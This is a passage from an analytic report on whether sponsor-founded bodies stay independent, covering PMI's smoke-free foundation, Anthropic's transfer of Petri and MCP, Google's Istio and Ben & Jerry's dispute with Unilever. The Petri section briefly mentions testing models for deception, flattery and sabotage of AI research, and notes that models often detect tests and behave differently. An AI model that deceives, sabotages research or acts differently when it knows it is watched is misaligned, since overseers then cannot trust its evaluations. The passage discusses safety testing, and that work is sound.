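The foundation's tax returns, collected on ProPublica's *Global Action To End Smoking Inc*, list contributions for each year from 2019. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* puts PMI's total contributions from 2017 through 2023 at $407 million. Subtracting the contributions listed for 2019 through 2023 leaves $84.5 million for 2017 and 2018.

| Year | Original pledge | Received from PMI |
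|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | $80 million | $84.5 million |
| 2019 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2020 | $80 million | $45 million |
| 2021 | $80 million | $40 million |
| 2022 | $80 million | $17.5 million |
| 2023 | $80 million | $140 million |
| 2024–2029 | $480 million | None |
| Total | $960 million | $407 million |

PMI therefore paid 42% of what it had pledged. The large figure for 2023 includes a regular payment of $17.5 million in July and a final grant of $122.5 million, which PMI made when the two sides ended the agreement that fall. Without the final grant, PMI would have paid 30% of its pledge.

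PMI's pledge was not a firm commitment. Each year's payment depended on the foundation's "requirements and operations", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. By 2022 the agreement allowed the foundation up to $35 million a year, but PMI paid only the $17.5 million minimum. The foundation would have had to sue PMI, its only donor, to enforce the original sum.

PMI may have had an ordinary reason for the first cut, because the foundation was not spending all it received. At the end of 2019 it had $60 million in net assets, three-quarters of a year's pledge. The original pledge of $80 million a year was also a small expense for PMI, about 0.1% of its revenue and 1% of its profit.

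### Where the money went

In *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2019), a letter to *The Lancet*, Legg, Peeters and colleagues examined the foundation's tax return for 2018 and concluded that the foundation "might be failing". It seemed to be struggling to recruit independent researchers and to spend its money on much besides public relations, and several senior staff had left within 21 months. According to *FSFW Tax Return* (2019), by the anti-tobacco watchdog STOP, the foundation spent $7.6 million on "communications" in 2018, most of which went to public relations companies.

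The pattern continued in 2019. Salaries, public relations and legal fees took almost a third of that year's $80 million budget, as Cohen and colleagues noted in the BMJ article, and only about one grantee in six appeared to be at an academic institution. The return from the first full year would be weak evidence on its own, since most organizations spend heavily on publicity when they launch.

Legg and colleagues published the broadest study in *Tobacco Control* in 2023. They collected more than 700 items over four years, including tax returns, press releases, research papers and grantees' websites, and compared them with a list of strategies that companies in many industries have used to influence science. They found that the foundation's papers included all seven kinds of research listed as "safe" for a sponsor. One survey, for example, asked people about their personal reasons for smoking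 but not about cigarette advertising. Some literature reviews relied on studies funded by tobacco companies without disclosing the funding.

The lack of a comparison group weakens the study. A scientist who favors e-cigarettes and has never taken tobacco money would also write papers that recommend them and criticize bans, and would match several items on the list. The researchers do not claim that anyone at the foundation meant to help PMI. The disclosure findings are harder to explain by sincere belief in e-cigarettes, because people who hold that belief can still say who pays them. Several articles did not mention the foundation's funding when they first appeared, and others named the foundation but left out PMI.

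Critics also point to timing. In January 2019, PMI published a statement urging anti-smoking groups to work with the industry, which it described as an opportunity to "seize" together. The foundation sent WHO's executive board a similarly worded letter the same month. The two might have coordinated, or they might have shared an opinion and responded separately to the same upcoming meetings. In a 2021 lawsuit, a former employee alleged that the foundation did PMI's bidding, but the parties settled within months and no court ruled on the claim.

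Most of these critics have a funder with its own views on the subject. Bloomberg Philanthropies supports several of the researchers at Bath and Johns Hopkins, and one of the charity's officials said PMI's new foundation had helped prompt it to start STOP. The researchers disclosed this funding in the BMJ article. Most of their evidence comes from public documents, so readers who distrust Bloomberg can check it.

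### Who refused to work with the foundation

WHO announced in 2017 that it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either. The tobacco treaty requires its members to protect health policy from the industry's interests, so WHO had little choice. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would not work with the foundation, according to *Heated tobacco products*, a review of the industry's strategy. The organizers of that year's World Conference on Tobacco or Health barred people affiliated with the foundation from attending.

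Yach tried again in 2019 with the letter to WHO's executive board. In a separate letter, 279 health organizations and experts urged WHO to refuse. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then told the board that WHO would not partner with the foundation, as *Public health round-up* reported.

Some organizations that had accepted the foundation's money changed their minds. BRAC Bangladesh, a large development charity, said in 2019 that it would return its grant. The University of Cape Town declined further funding after pressure from its health sciences staff. Ogilvy, the foundation's public relations firm, stopped working for it, partly to avoid conflicts with clients in health care. A filmmaker who had worked on the launch said that the Gates Foundation or Bloomberg's charity would contribute, but both quickly denied it. In June 2020 the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World changed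 its website from saying that it "expects" money from other donors to saying that it "may seek" some.

The foundation also had difficulty publishing. In November 2018, the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* stopped accepting papers funded by tobacco companies. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018) extended the ban to groups that such companies support. The foundation was nevertheless preparing a special issue for the journal, and its public relations firm asked that Yach be allowed to pick contributors from the foundation's grantees. The journal withdrew the issue in October 2019, when its managing editors learned where the foundation's money came from.

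In 2020 another journal, *Drugs and Alcohol Today*, published nine articles on the tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The journal did not disclose that its chief editor and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine articles, citing "credible concerns" about the editing. Legg, Legendre and Gilmore studied the foundation's publishing practices and found that it had several times tried to hide its direct ties to PMI, according to a summary in the National Committee Against Smoking's *The Scientific Opacity of PMI's Smoke-Free World Foundation* (2021).

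Not every institution refused to work with the foundation. The University of California approved a grant from it, and the *American Journal of Public Health* invited its staff to write a commentary. But enough institutions stayed away to change the pool of possible grantees. The foundation said it would concentrate on poorer countries, yet from 2020 through 2022 organizations there received an average of 8% of its grant money each year, while those in the US, the UK and the EU got 85%. The refusals may explain some of that gap.

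These refusals may also explain some of the slant that Legg and colleagues found. If researchers who distrust the industry turn down the money, those who accept it will mostly be people who already agree with the foundation or have worked with tobacco companies. Their papers will tend to favor e-cigarettes even if PMI never contacts them. The slanted papers then give the next university another reason to refuse. More donors from outside the industry could have broken this cycle by giving cautious researchers money they could accept, but those donors had the same objection to PMI.

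Few sponsors have a reputation as bad as a cigarette company's, so other bodies with one funder should expect a milder reaction. *Tobacco Control* and other critics could point to decades of misconduct. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the foundation's rejection entirely to its funding and its position as an industry proxy, not to the policies it supported.

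### Judging research by its methods

Yach objected that industry-funded research was "robust" and that nobody should reject a study just because of who had carried it out or paid for it. He also saw "a confluence of interest" between PMI and public health, since both wanted less harm from smoking. Before he took PMI's money, he had written that academic naivety about tobacco companies' intentions was "no longer excusable".

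There is a good case for his view of research. Other scientists can check a study's design, rerun its analysis and repeat the experiment, whoever paid for it. The foundation said it required its researchers to publish their raw data and welcomed independent reviews of its work. More than a billion people smoke, so ignoring a sound result because of its funder could lead to deaths. Tobacco companies also pay for much of the research on newer nicotine products. Legg and colleagues accept that some of these products may help reduce smoking.

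But readers can only check the methods of studies that somebody has carried out. If a foundation pays for ten careful trials of e-cigarettes and no studies of cigarette taxes, all ten papers may be correct, but a health minister who reads them will learn nothing about taxes. Van der Eijk and colleagues note that the industry's earlier research bodies had served it partly by choosing what not to fund. Yach's argument is therefore a good reason to read a particular paper from the foundation, but a weaker reason to trust its choice of topics, which the pledge agreement had already narrowed.

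Some critics were open to tobacco money under certain conditions. In 2009 Cohen and several colleagues had proposed eight criteria for when researchers might accept it, and Yach claimed that the foundation met them. Cohen and a co-author replied that it did not, because it lacked independence, left room for conflicts of interest and brought PMI clear public relations gains. Van der Eijk and colleagues suggested that the law should force companies to pay, and that the money should go to an existing agency or charity that hired its staff openly. The Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking group, began in a similar way, with money that tobacco companies had to pay under a 1998 legal settlement. Yach compared his foundation to it, but PMI had chosen to pay and had chosen who received the money.

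### After the last payment

When the pledge ended in 2023, the foundation hired Clifford Douglas, a former head of tobacco control at the American Cancer Society, as its president. Douglas said he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke Free World Unveils New Name* (2024). The foundation adopted a policy against taking money from makers of tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine products. In May 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

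The final $122.5 million was enough for seven years at $17.5 million a year. This gave the foundation a real gain in independence, because PMI no longer had a budget to approve each year. The cancer federation UICC wrongly claimed in *Philip Morris-funded foundation changes name but maintains pro-tobacco agenda* (2024) that the foundation "continues to receive substantial funding" from PMI. The foundation's tax return for 2024 lists only $35,317 in contributions, from one or more unnamed donors, for its work in Malawi. Legg (2023) complains more accurately in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s rebrand is imminent* that the foundation still depends on money PMI gave it.

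The bylaws still allow the foundation to accept tobacco money, so the board could drop its new policy against it. A new conflict-of-interest rule requires people to disclose stakes in tobacco or nicotine companies only if they are at least 5%, which for a large company would be worth billions of dollars. All six directors the foundation paid in 2024 were already on the board in 2020. Douglas left in June 2025, during a restructuring, and Heidi Goldstein, the foundation's chief lawyer since at least 2020, took over.

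Outsiders were not persuaded either. WHO repeated its refusal a month after the change of name. STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026) reports that the number of grants the foundation made fell from 60 in 2022 to 38 in 2025, and its grant payments from $27.7 million to $13.1 million. STOP suggests that more researchers may be refusing the money. That is possible, but a foundation with no new income would have to cut its grants anyway.

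The foundation received less than $6,000 in new contributions in 2025. Its assets fell by about $14 million that year, to $115 million, and at that rate would last roughly eight more years. To operate indefinitely on 4% of its assets a year, it would have to spend less than $5 million annually, about a sixth of what it spent in 2024.

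## Handing a tool or protocol to a neutral body: Petri, the Model Context Protocol and Istio

PMI's foundation began with money and had to earn a reputation. A company can also give an outside body software that people already use, as Anthropic has done twice. In December 2025 it gave away the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. In May 2026 it handed Petri, its tool for testing how models behave, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

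Both gifts transferred stewardship, meaning responsibility for maintaining a tool or standard, including the power to decide how it changes. A company can also hand over only part of this, as Google did in 2020 with Istio, a program that manages traffic between the parts of large online services. Google's partner IBM publicly objected.

### What has to move

All three projects are open source, so their licenses already let anyone copy, change and use the code. *Open and neutral* (Suchter, 2020), Google's notice about Istio, points out that the license withheld only the freedom to use the name or logo in a way that would confuse consumers. People who dislike how a company runs such a project can start a fork, a separate version built from the same code. A sponsor that gives away only the code therefore gives very little, and a complete transfer has to include several other things.

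| What moves | What its holder controls | What a fork can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Which changes enter the official version | Copy the code and start a new repository |
| Trademarks | Who may use the name and logo | Choose a new name |
| Domain and package names | Where users find instructions and downloads | Register new ones and tell users about them |
| Maintainers | Daily review and repair of the code | Recruit them or train others |
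| Right to set direction | Which features, tests or rules come next | Set the direction of the fork only |
| Money | Salaries, computers and security checks | Find other funders |

A project's name and maintainers are the hardest parts to replace. Suppose a testing group forks a company's safety test because it thinks the official version has become too lenient. The group can copy all the code within minutes, but regulators and journalists know the test by its original name. When the company announces that a new model has passed, they will probably not ask which version it used.

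Maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept. They know why the code works as it does and which fixes have failed before. Most of them usually work for the sponsor, which can reassign them without breaking any license. A new steward that owns the name but has no maintainers will soon be distributing an outdated program.

The possibility of a fork restrains a project's steward. If Google had damaged Istio, IBM's engineers could have continued developing a copy. A small safety tool that only one team understands is less protected in this way.

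### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Petri uses one AI model to test another. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model turns it into a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and faking tool results. A third model, the "judge", then scores the transcript for problems such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

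Petri's steward decides what the standard test contains. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the software comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. Users can write their own, but many will use the ones supplied.

Small choices in Petri's setup can affect its results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested the effect of giving Petri's auditor extra material. In some cases, an auditor with access to a codebase drew out less of the behavior under study from the target model. Giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behavior had no convincing benefit. A company that controlled the defaults could therefore make its own models look safer, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic said the handover would help Petri stay independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

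Much of the practical control over Petri seems to have moved to Meridian. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) directed users to an earlier repository, but by October *Audit tools of the trade* cited one that belongs to Meridian. The documentation describes Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and AISI's Red Team, and mentions Anthropic's alignment team only as the source of the original work. PyPI, the main site for downloading Python software, lists Petri and two add-ons under the account of JJ Allaire, a founder of Meridian. Other people may also have publishing rights, but Meridian can evidently release new versions without going through Anthropic.

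Allaire also has the experience to maintain Petri. It runs on Inspect, a general toolkit for testing AI models that he developed during a sabbatical with AISI (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). He also founded RStudio, now called Posit, which makes widely used data analysis software. According to AISI's *Inspect*, Meridian and AISI now develop the toolkit together, and two well-known testing groups, Apollo Research and METR, have built their own tests on it. Meridian's most visible partner is therefore a government institute, which is reassuring for a tool that tests companies' models.

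The legal and financial terms are much less clear. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic is giving up direct control, but in its announcement Anthropic gives no terms and does not say who owns the Petri name, whether it will pay for further work or whether it could ever take the project back. Neither the announcement nor the documentation names Meridian's funders or directors.

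That leaves outsiders unable to check the main thing Anthropic wanted them to believe. If Anthropic supplied most of Meridian's budget, the nonprofit would be in the same position as the invented institute whose grant was about to expire. There is no evidence that Anthropic does, and Meridian may have several funders with no stake in the results. Publishing a list of its funders and the transfer agreement would take almost no effort.

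Petri would depend on AI companies' models even if Meridian had a perfect charter. In the documentation's examples, one Claude model acts as auditor and another as judge in a test of an OpenAI model. Users can choose other models, but anyone who copies the examples relies on Anthropic's models to grade a competitor's.

The companies also control access to the models under test. Petri's scenarios can involve harmful requests, and its documentation says that providers may block accounts that send too many. A company would have an ordinary safety reason to block such an account, but doing so could also stop an unwelcome test. Moving the repository doesn't change this, so Meridian would need a promise of access from each company.

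### The Model Context Protocol and its paying members

MCP gives AI models a common way to reach tools, data and applications. By the time Anthropic gave the protocol away, developers had created more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer these connections, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation to be new home for MCP*. Anthropic's competitors had adopted it too, including OpenAI in ChatGPT and Google in Gemini. They had reason to worry that Anthropic could change the protocol to suit Claude.

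The new owner is the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many shared software projects. The fund launched on December 9, 2025, with MCP, OpenAI's AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block's goose. Its eight top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

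Companies buy most of the seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The dues for organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation are listed below. Other organizations pay up to $20,000 more.

| Membership | Dues | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each, for at most eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
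| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

All eight Platinum places are taken. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) named 18 companies among the new Gold members in February 2026. At list prices, those 18 would pay $3.6 million, more than the $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members, but the whole Gold tier had one board representative, from Shopify. The founding companies therefore have far more votes per dollar than Gold members. These arrangements could change, since the membership terms are subject to the foundation's charter and let the foundation alter or end benefits at any time.

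Anthropic has one of the eight Platinum seats, so it cannot control the board. This limits the original sponsor much more than the Oversight Board's trust limits Meta, which still appoints the trustees. But Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, so the eight companies are not all independent of one another.

The board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. Its stated job is to decide what joins the foundation, by setting requirements for new projects and reviewing proposals to add them. Anyone can watch its meetings. MCP's own maintainers were still working out how to fix the protocol's security problems, and at least one of the core maintainers, Paul Carleton, works for Anthropic. Nalley wrote that a formal governance model would define how MCP accepts changes, but that model was still to come in February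 2026.

So Anthropic probably kept more influence over MCP through its engineers than through its board seat. The people who designed a protocol are usually the best qualified to repair it, so this isn't a sign of bad faith, but Anthropic could slow the work by moving a few employees to other projects. The foundation will have a stronger claim to neutrality once other companies supply a large share of the maintainers.

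Nalley cites MCP Apps as an early sign that the transfer worked. OpenAI and Anthropic released this shared extension, which lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, in January 2026, and he says MCP's move to neutral governance made it possible. The move may have helped, but the release came only seven weeks after the foundation's launch and built on software that OpenAI and independent developers already had. OpenAI had also adopted MCP in ChatGPT while Anthropic still owned the protocol, so rivals were evidently willing to use it before the transfer, though they might not have kept investing in it without the transfer.

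The foundation is neutral between companies but not independent of the industry. This is mostly fine for a protocol, since the companies that pay for it also need it to work. But they may care less about some risks to the public, such as a problem Nalley describes in which attackers trick users into granting access to their accounts. A consumer group could join the foundation for free and take part in technical discussions, but it could not vote on how much to spend on the problem.

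The same arrangement would suit Petri badly. Several Platinum members develop the kind of models that Petri tests, so they would be helping to design tests of their own models. Anthropic compared the two handovers in its announcement, but a safety test needs a steward that is independent of all the AI companies, while a protocol mainly needs one that no single company controls.

### Google keeps Istio

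Google had already given away an important project, Kubernetes, its software for running programs across many computers. In 2015 it contributed Kubernetes to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation. Google kept using Kubernetes in its cloud business, and its competitors used it in theirs. The CNCF now has nearly 800 members.

Istio runs on top of Kubernetes, which Google had handed to a neutral body, and IBM thought Google would do the same with Istio. IBM had helped found the project and had merged its own program, Amalgam8, into it. But on July 8, 2020, Google announced that it would transfer the trademarks of Istio and two other Google projects, Angular and Gerrit, to the Open Usage Commons, a new organization that Google had created.

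IBM complained that day, with vice president Jason McGee writing that "there was an agreement" from the start to contribute Istio to the CNCF "when it was mature". Data Center Knowledge's *Istio community wary Google's new open source trademark protection scheme* reported that he called Google's plan disappointing because it lacked open governance.

Other accounts support the substance of IBM's complaint. SiliconANGLE later wrote that Google had long promised to transfer Istio to the CNCF and "suddenly reneged" in 2020. But *DevOps deeper dive Google roils open source community* refers only to an expectation on IBM's part, and McGee's words don't make clear whether the agreement was in writing. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, had also said a few months earlier that Istio would go to a foundation, according to DevClass' *Istio will follow Knative to Cloud Native Computing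 Foundation*. Google could argue that the Open Usage Commons was such a foundation.

Google had a reasonable case for its plan. If the license already gave people everything except the name, moving the name to a separate organization removed the last restriction. TechTarget reported that the organization's board included people from universities, other open-source foundations and a cloud services company. Google also said it remained committed to the CNCF, according to SDxCentral's *Google committed to CNCF despite Istio snub* (2020).

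The trademark mattered to at least one large user. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's chief software officer, told TechTarget that if one company controlled a project's trademark, the project was "something we can't use". He was convinced that Istio was moving toward open governance, and he did not much care which foundation received it.

But the Open Usage Commons took no role in running Istio. Contributors still had to sign an agreement written specifically for Google. The project planned to add users to its steering committee but had not yet elected any. Google was also Istio's main contributor, so it employed many of the people whose work the project needed. IBM could now rely on the name and still have little say over the software's development, which had been McGee's complaint.

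Google finally contributed Istio to the CNCF in 2022, just after contributing Knative, another project it developed with IBM and others. In 2019 Google had said it would not donate Knative to any foundation "for the foreseeable future". Pressure from IBM and other companies may have changed its mind. DevClass suggests that Google had held back for fear of losing a commercial advantage, which is plausible, since both projects were important parts of its cloud platform. But Kubernetes was also an important part of that platform, and Google had donated it within about a year of releasing it.

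### What a binding promise could have changed

If Google had signed a transfer covenant when IBM merged Amalgam8 into Istio, IBM could have asked a court in 2020 to order the transfer, instead of only responding with a blog post. IBM would have been well placed to enforce the covenant because it had its own money and lawyers and a commercial reason to use them.

IBM may have had a legal argument even without a signed contract. It gave its code to the project, and American courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But the condition McGee described would have been a problem in any court, because Google could have said that Istio was not yet mature, and nobody had defined "mature".

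A useful covenant would have set a date for the handover, or tied it to an event that outsiders could check, such as a third company outside Google starting to sell a service based on Istio. It would also have listed the trademarks, domain names and control of the repository, and required Google to replace its own contributor agreement. The CNCF decides which projects to accept, so the covenant would have needed to name a second recipient in case the CNCF refused.

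Such a promise might have brought the full transfer forward by two years or more, but it could not have made the project healthy afterward. Although a court can order a company to hand over a trademark, it is very unlikely to make the company's engineers keep improving software that now belongs to someone else. Google might also have refused to sign. IBM would then have had to decide whether to contribute its code anyway, but it would at least have known Google's position before giving up Amalgam8.

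Anthropic has already transferred Petri and MCP, so a covenant would matter only for what remains to be settled. Meridian would benefit most from clear ownership of the Petri name, continued access to Claude models for testing and long notice before Anthropic ends any support. For MCP, Anthropic could promise to keep a minimum number of maintainers on the project until other companies supply enough of their own.

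### Transfer without starving the project

Companies sometimes say they need to keep a young project because an early transfer could leave it without resources. This concern is reasonable, because a manager who can easily justify paying ten engineers to work on the company's own product may find it harder once an outside foundation owns it. The foundation might have no donors, and its new staff might not understand the code. Users could then be worse off than when a biased company ran the project, even though the foundation is neutral.

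Kubernetes and MCP suggest that software many companies depend on can avoid this. In 2018 Google gave the CNCF $9 million in cloud computing credits over three years, so that other contributors could take over the systems used to build and test Kubernetes. The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members less than three months after its launch. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* later reported further growth in membership, and by then the foundation had an executive director. Neither case suggests that Google or Anthropic needed to keep control to attract money. But both projects were already popular when they moved, and less popular ones may attract far fewer members.

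The objection is stronger for Petri. Companies pay for MCP because they want their products to work together, but they have less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass them. Petri's maintainers also have to keep making its scenarios more realistic, because models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Running all the default scenarios once, with up to 30 turns in each, typically takes a few hours and incurs noticeable fees to the companies whose models are used.

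The sponsor can deal with this by continuing to pay after it gives up control. Anthropic's charter set out a transfer of board seats to its trust in stages, and a software company can hand over a project the same way. It could transfer the name and the right to set direction on the first day, while its engineers stay for a year to train their successors.

Suppose the project needs four engineers for three years, at a cost of $500,000 each per year, or $6 million in total. If the company pays the whole sum irrevocably at the start, the new steward can hire the engineers itself. Lending employees would be simpler, but they would still depend on the company for promotion and might hesitate to add a test that the company's newest model is likely to fail.

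## Independence promised when a company is sold: Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind

IBM gave its code to Istio without an enforceable written promise from Google. Owners selling a company have more leverage, because they can refuse to sell until the buyer signs one. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got a detailed agreement from its buyer, Unilever, in 2000, and the two have fought over it in court on and off since 2022. When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised an ethics board, but it never publicly named the board's members.

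### What Unilever signed

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign as well as to sell ice cream. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and several buyers were interested. In April 2000 Unilever announced an agreed offer of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). Clark (2000), in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*, reported that rival bids were at most about $38 a share.

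Unilever also agreed to an "independent board" of eleven, on which it would fill only two seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine would go to "Class I" directors, who would elect their own successors and guard Ben & Jerry's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the agreement and its companion documents divided power.

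| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Social mission and integrity of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing, use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block a decision it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
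| Election of Class I directors | The Class I directors |
| Removal of a Class I director | Unilever, but only if a majority of the Class I directors ask in writing |

These arrangements had no end date. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," the company's chief counsel later said, according to the directors. But Unilever had to continue the company's charitable donations only for a minimum of ten years, partly through the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate nonprofit. It kept paying after that, and by the directors' count the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years.

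Most of the board's powers only allowed it to refuse proposals. Everyone who would carry out its wishes, including the website staff, worked for a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen.

Enforcement was also a problem from the start. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) submitted to a court with *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, has three parties: Unilever's subsidiary Conopco, a company formed for the merger, and Ben & Jerry's. Once the sale closed, Conopco owned Ben & Jerry's, so Unilever had made its promises to a company it now controlled. A Ben & Jerry's spokesman told Clark that two directors would have the power to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. That right did not cover every later dispute, so it did not fully solve the problem.

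### The fight over the West Bank

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they kept a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted a standard against genetically modified ones. They sometimes considered suing, but the arrangement seems to have worked well enough.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board, led by Anuradha Mittal, resolved to end sales in the settlements. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license, which was due to expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving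 Israel.

The board could not control the announcement. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that Unilever had violated the acquisition agreement.

Accounts differ on whether Unilever had accepted the decision. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections. The directors say that Unilever supported them at first, and that Kevin Havelock, a senior Unilever executive, voted for the resolution. Both accounts could be accurate if Unilever was willing to leave the settlements but not the whole country.

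At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotting Israel. Zinger sued. His contract as a licensee was about to expire, but in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the Hebrew trademarks and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely.

Unilever did this without the board's consent. The directors sued in July to block the deal, which they said conflicted with the company's "core values" (Fortune, 2022). The board had the right to approve uses of the trademark, but the agreement described this as a power to stop actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and this deal was Unilever's. Another clause barred Unilever from preventing the board from doing its job. The two sides settled that December, before a court decided whether the agreement let the board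 block Unilever's own actions.

In the settlement, Unilever again acknowledged the directors' authority and agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. In 2023 it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors probably would not have got these commitments, worth at least $25 million in total, without a contract to sue over.

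But the settlement also led to more disputes. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that the rejection was reasonable. Mittal named two more, Unilever rejected those too, and the directors went back to court in November 2024.

### The directors' account

The directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation set out their case in a joint brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They say that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. They also say that Unilever blocked three more statements about Gaza within six months, and that in January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, who ran its ice cream business, stopped a post about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change because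 it mentioned Donald Trump.

Much of the alleged pressure went through the chief executive, Dave Stever. According to the brief, ter Kulve told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to fire him if the directors did not change. Stever's performance review criticized him for giving in to the directors. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it was replacing Stever and gave it four days to respond. If this is accurate, the duty to consult the board about the choice of chief executive did very little to protect one who cooperated with the board.

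Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

In April 2025 Unilever demanded an audit of the foundation, the first in 24 years, then withheld most of the money due to the foundation that May. The directors say that the merger agreement gave Unilever no right to an audit, that Unilever's litigation lawyers helped run this one, and that the audit found no wrongdoing. Unilever has refused to give them the auditor's report. It says the trustees resisted basic oversight.

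Mittal was a trustee of the foundation, which had given money to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that she ran and that paid her a salary. Any funder could reasonably want to know how the trustees had handled that conflict of interest. But the directors had reason to suspect Unilever's motives, because it had funded the foundation for two decades without an audit and asked for one five months after they sued.

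In October 2025 Magnum, the company Unilever was creating to take over its ice cream brands, presented seven allegations against Mittal to her colleagues, including ones about the Oakland Institute grants and a "toxic" working environment. The directors unanimously rejected all seven in a letter, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2025). They claim that Unilever executives had offered Mittal a prominent position in a well-funded nonprofit if the board dropped its lawsuit, and had threatened to disparage her in the new company's prospectus if it did not. In a footnote, they concede that Unilever remembers the conversation as a proposal that Mittal could oversee applications for money from a trust.

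These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and no trial has tested them. The directors also had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging quotations. Still, many of the claims concern emails, performance reviews and dated payments, which would be hard to invent in a case where both sides can demand documents.

### New rules for who could serve

Unilever completed the spin-off of Magnum in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum, now run by ter Kulve, had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance.

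Within about ten days, Magnum changed the bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including time already served. The limit disqualified Mittal at once and two colleagues by the end of the year. The rest were required to sign Magnum's code of conduct, which the directors say would have given the company control over their personal phones and social media, and they resigned instead. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of activism at Ben & Jerry's whom the directors had just chosen. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight members had gone by late January 2026, leaving two with links to the parent company.

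Under the merger agreement, the owner may remove a Class I director only at the written request of a majority of the Class I directors, and nobody had made such a request. Magnum says that it removed no one. It says that it lawfully amended the bylaws as sole shareholder, and that some directors no longer met the requirements. The directors reply that an owner cannot use a bylaw to escape a contract, and cite a New York case from 1879.

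Their argument seems stronger on the purpose of the clause. A rule against removing directors does not protect them if the owner can write new qualifications that they fail. Nine years is an ordinary limit for a board, and members of Meta's Oversight Board have the same maximum. The problem is that Magnum imposed the limit alone, retroactively and during a lawsuit. The negotiators in 2000 could have prevented this by requiring the Class I directors' consent to any change in who may serve.

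### The ruling of August 2026

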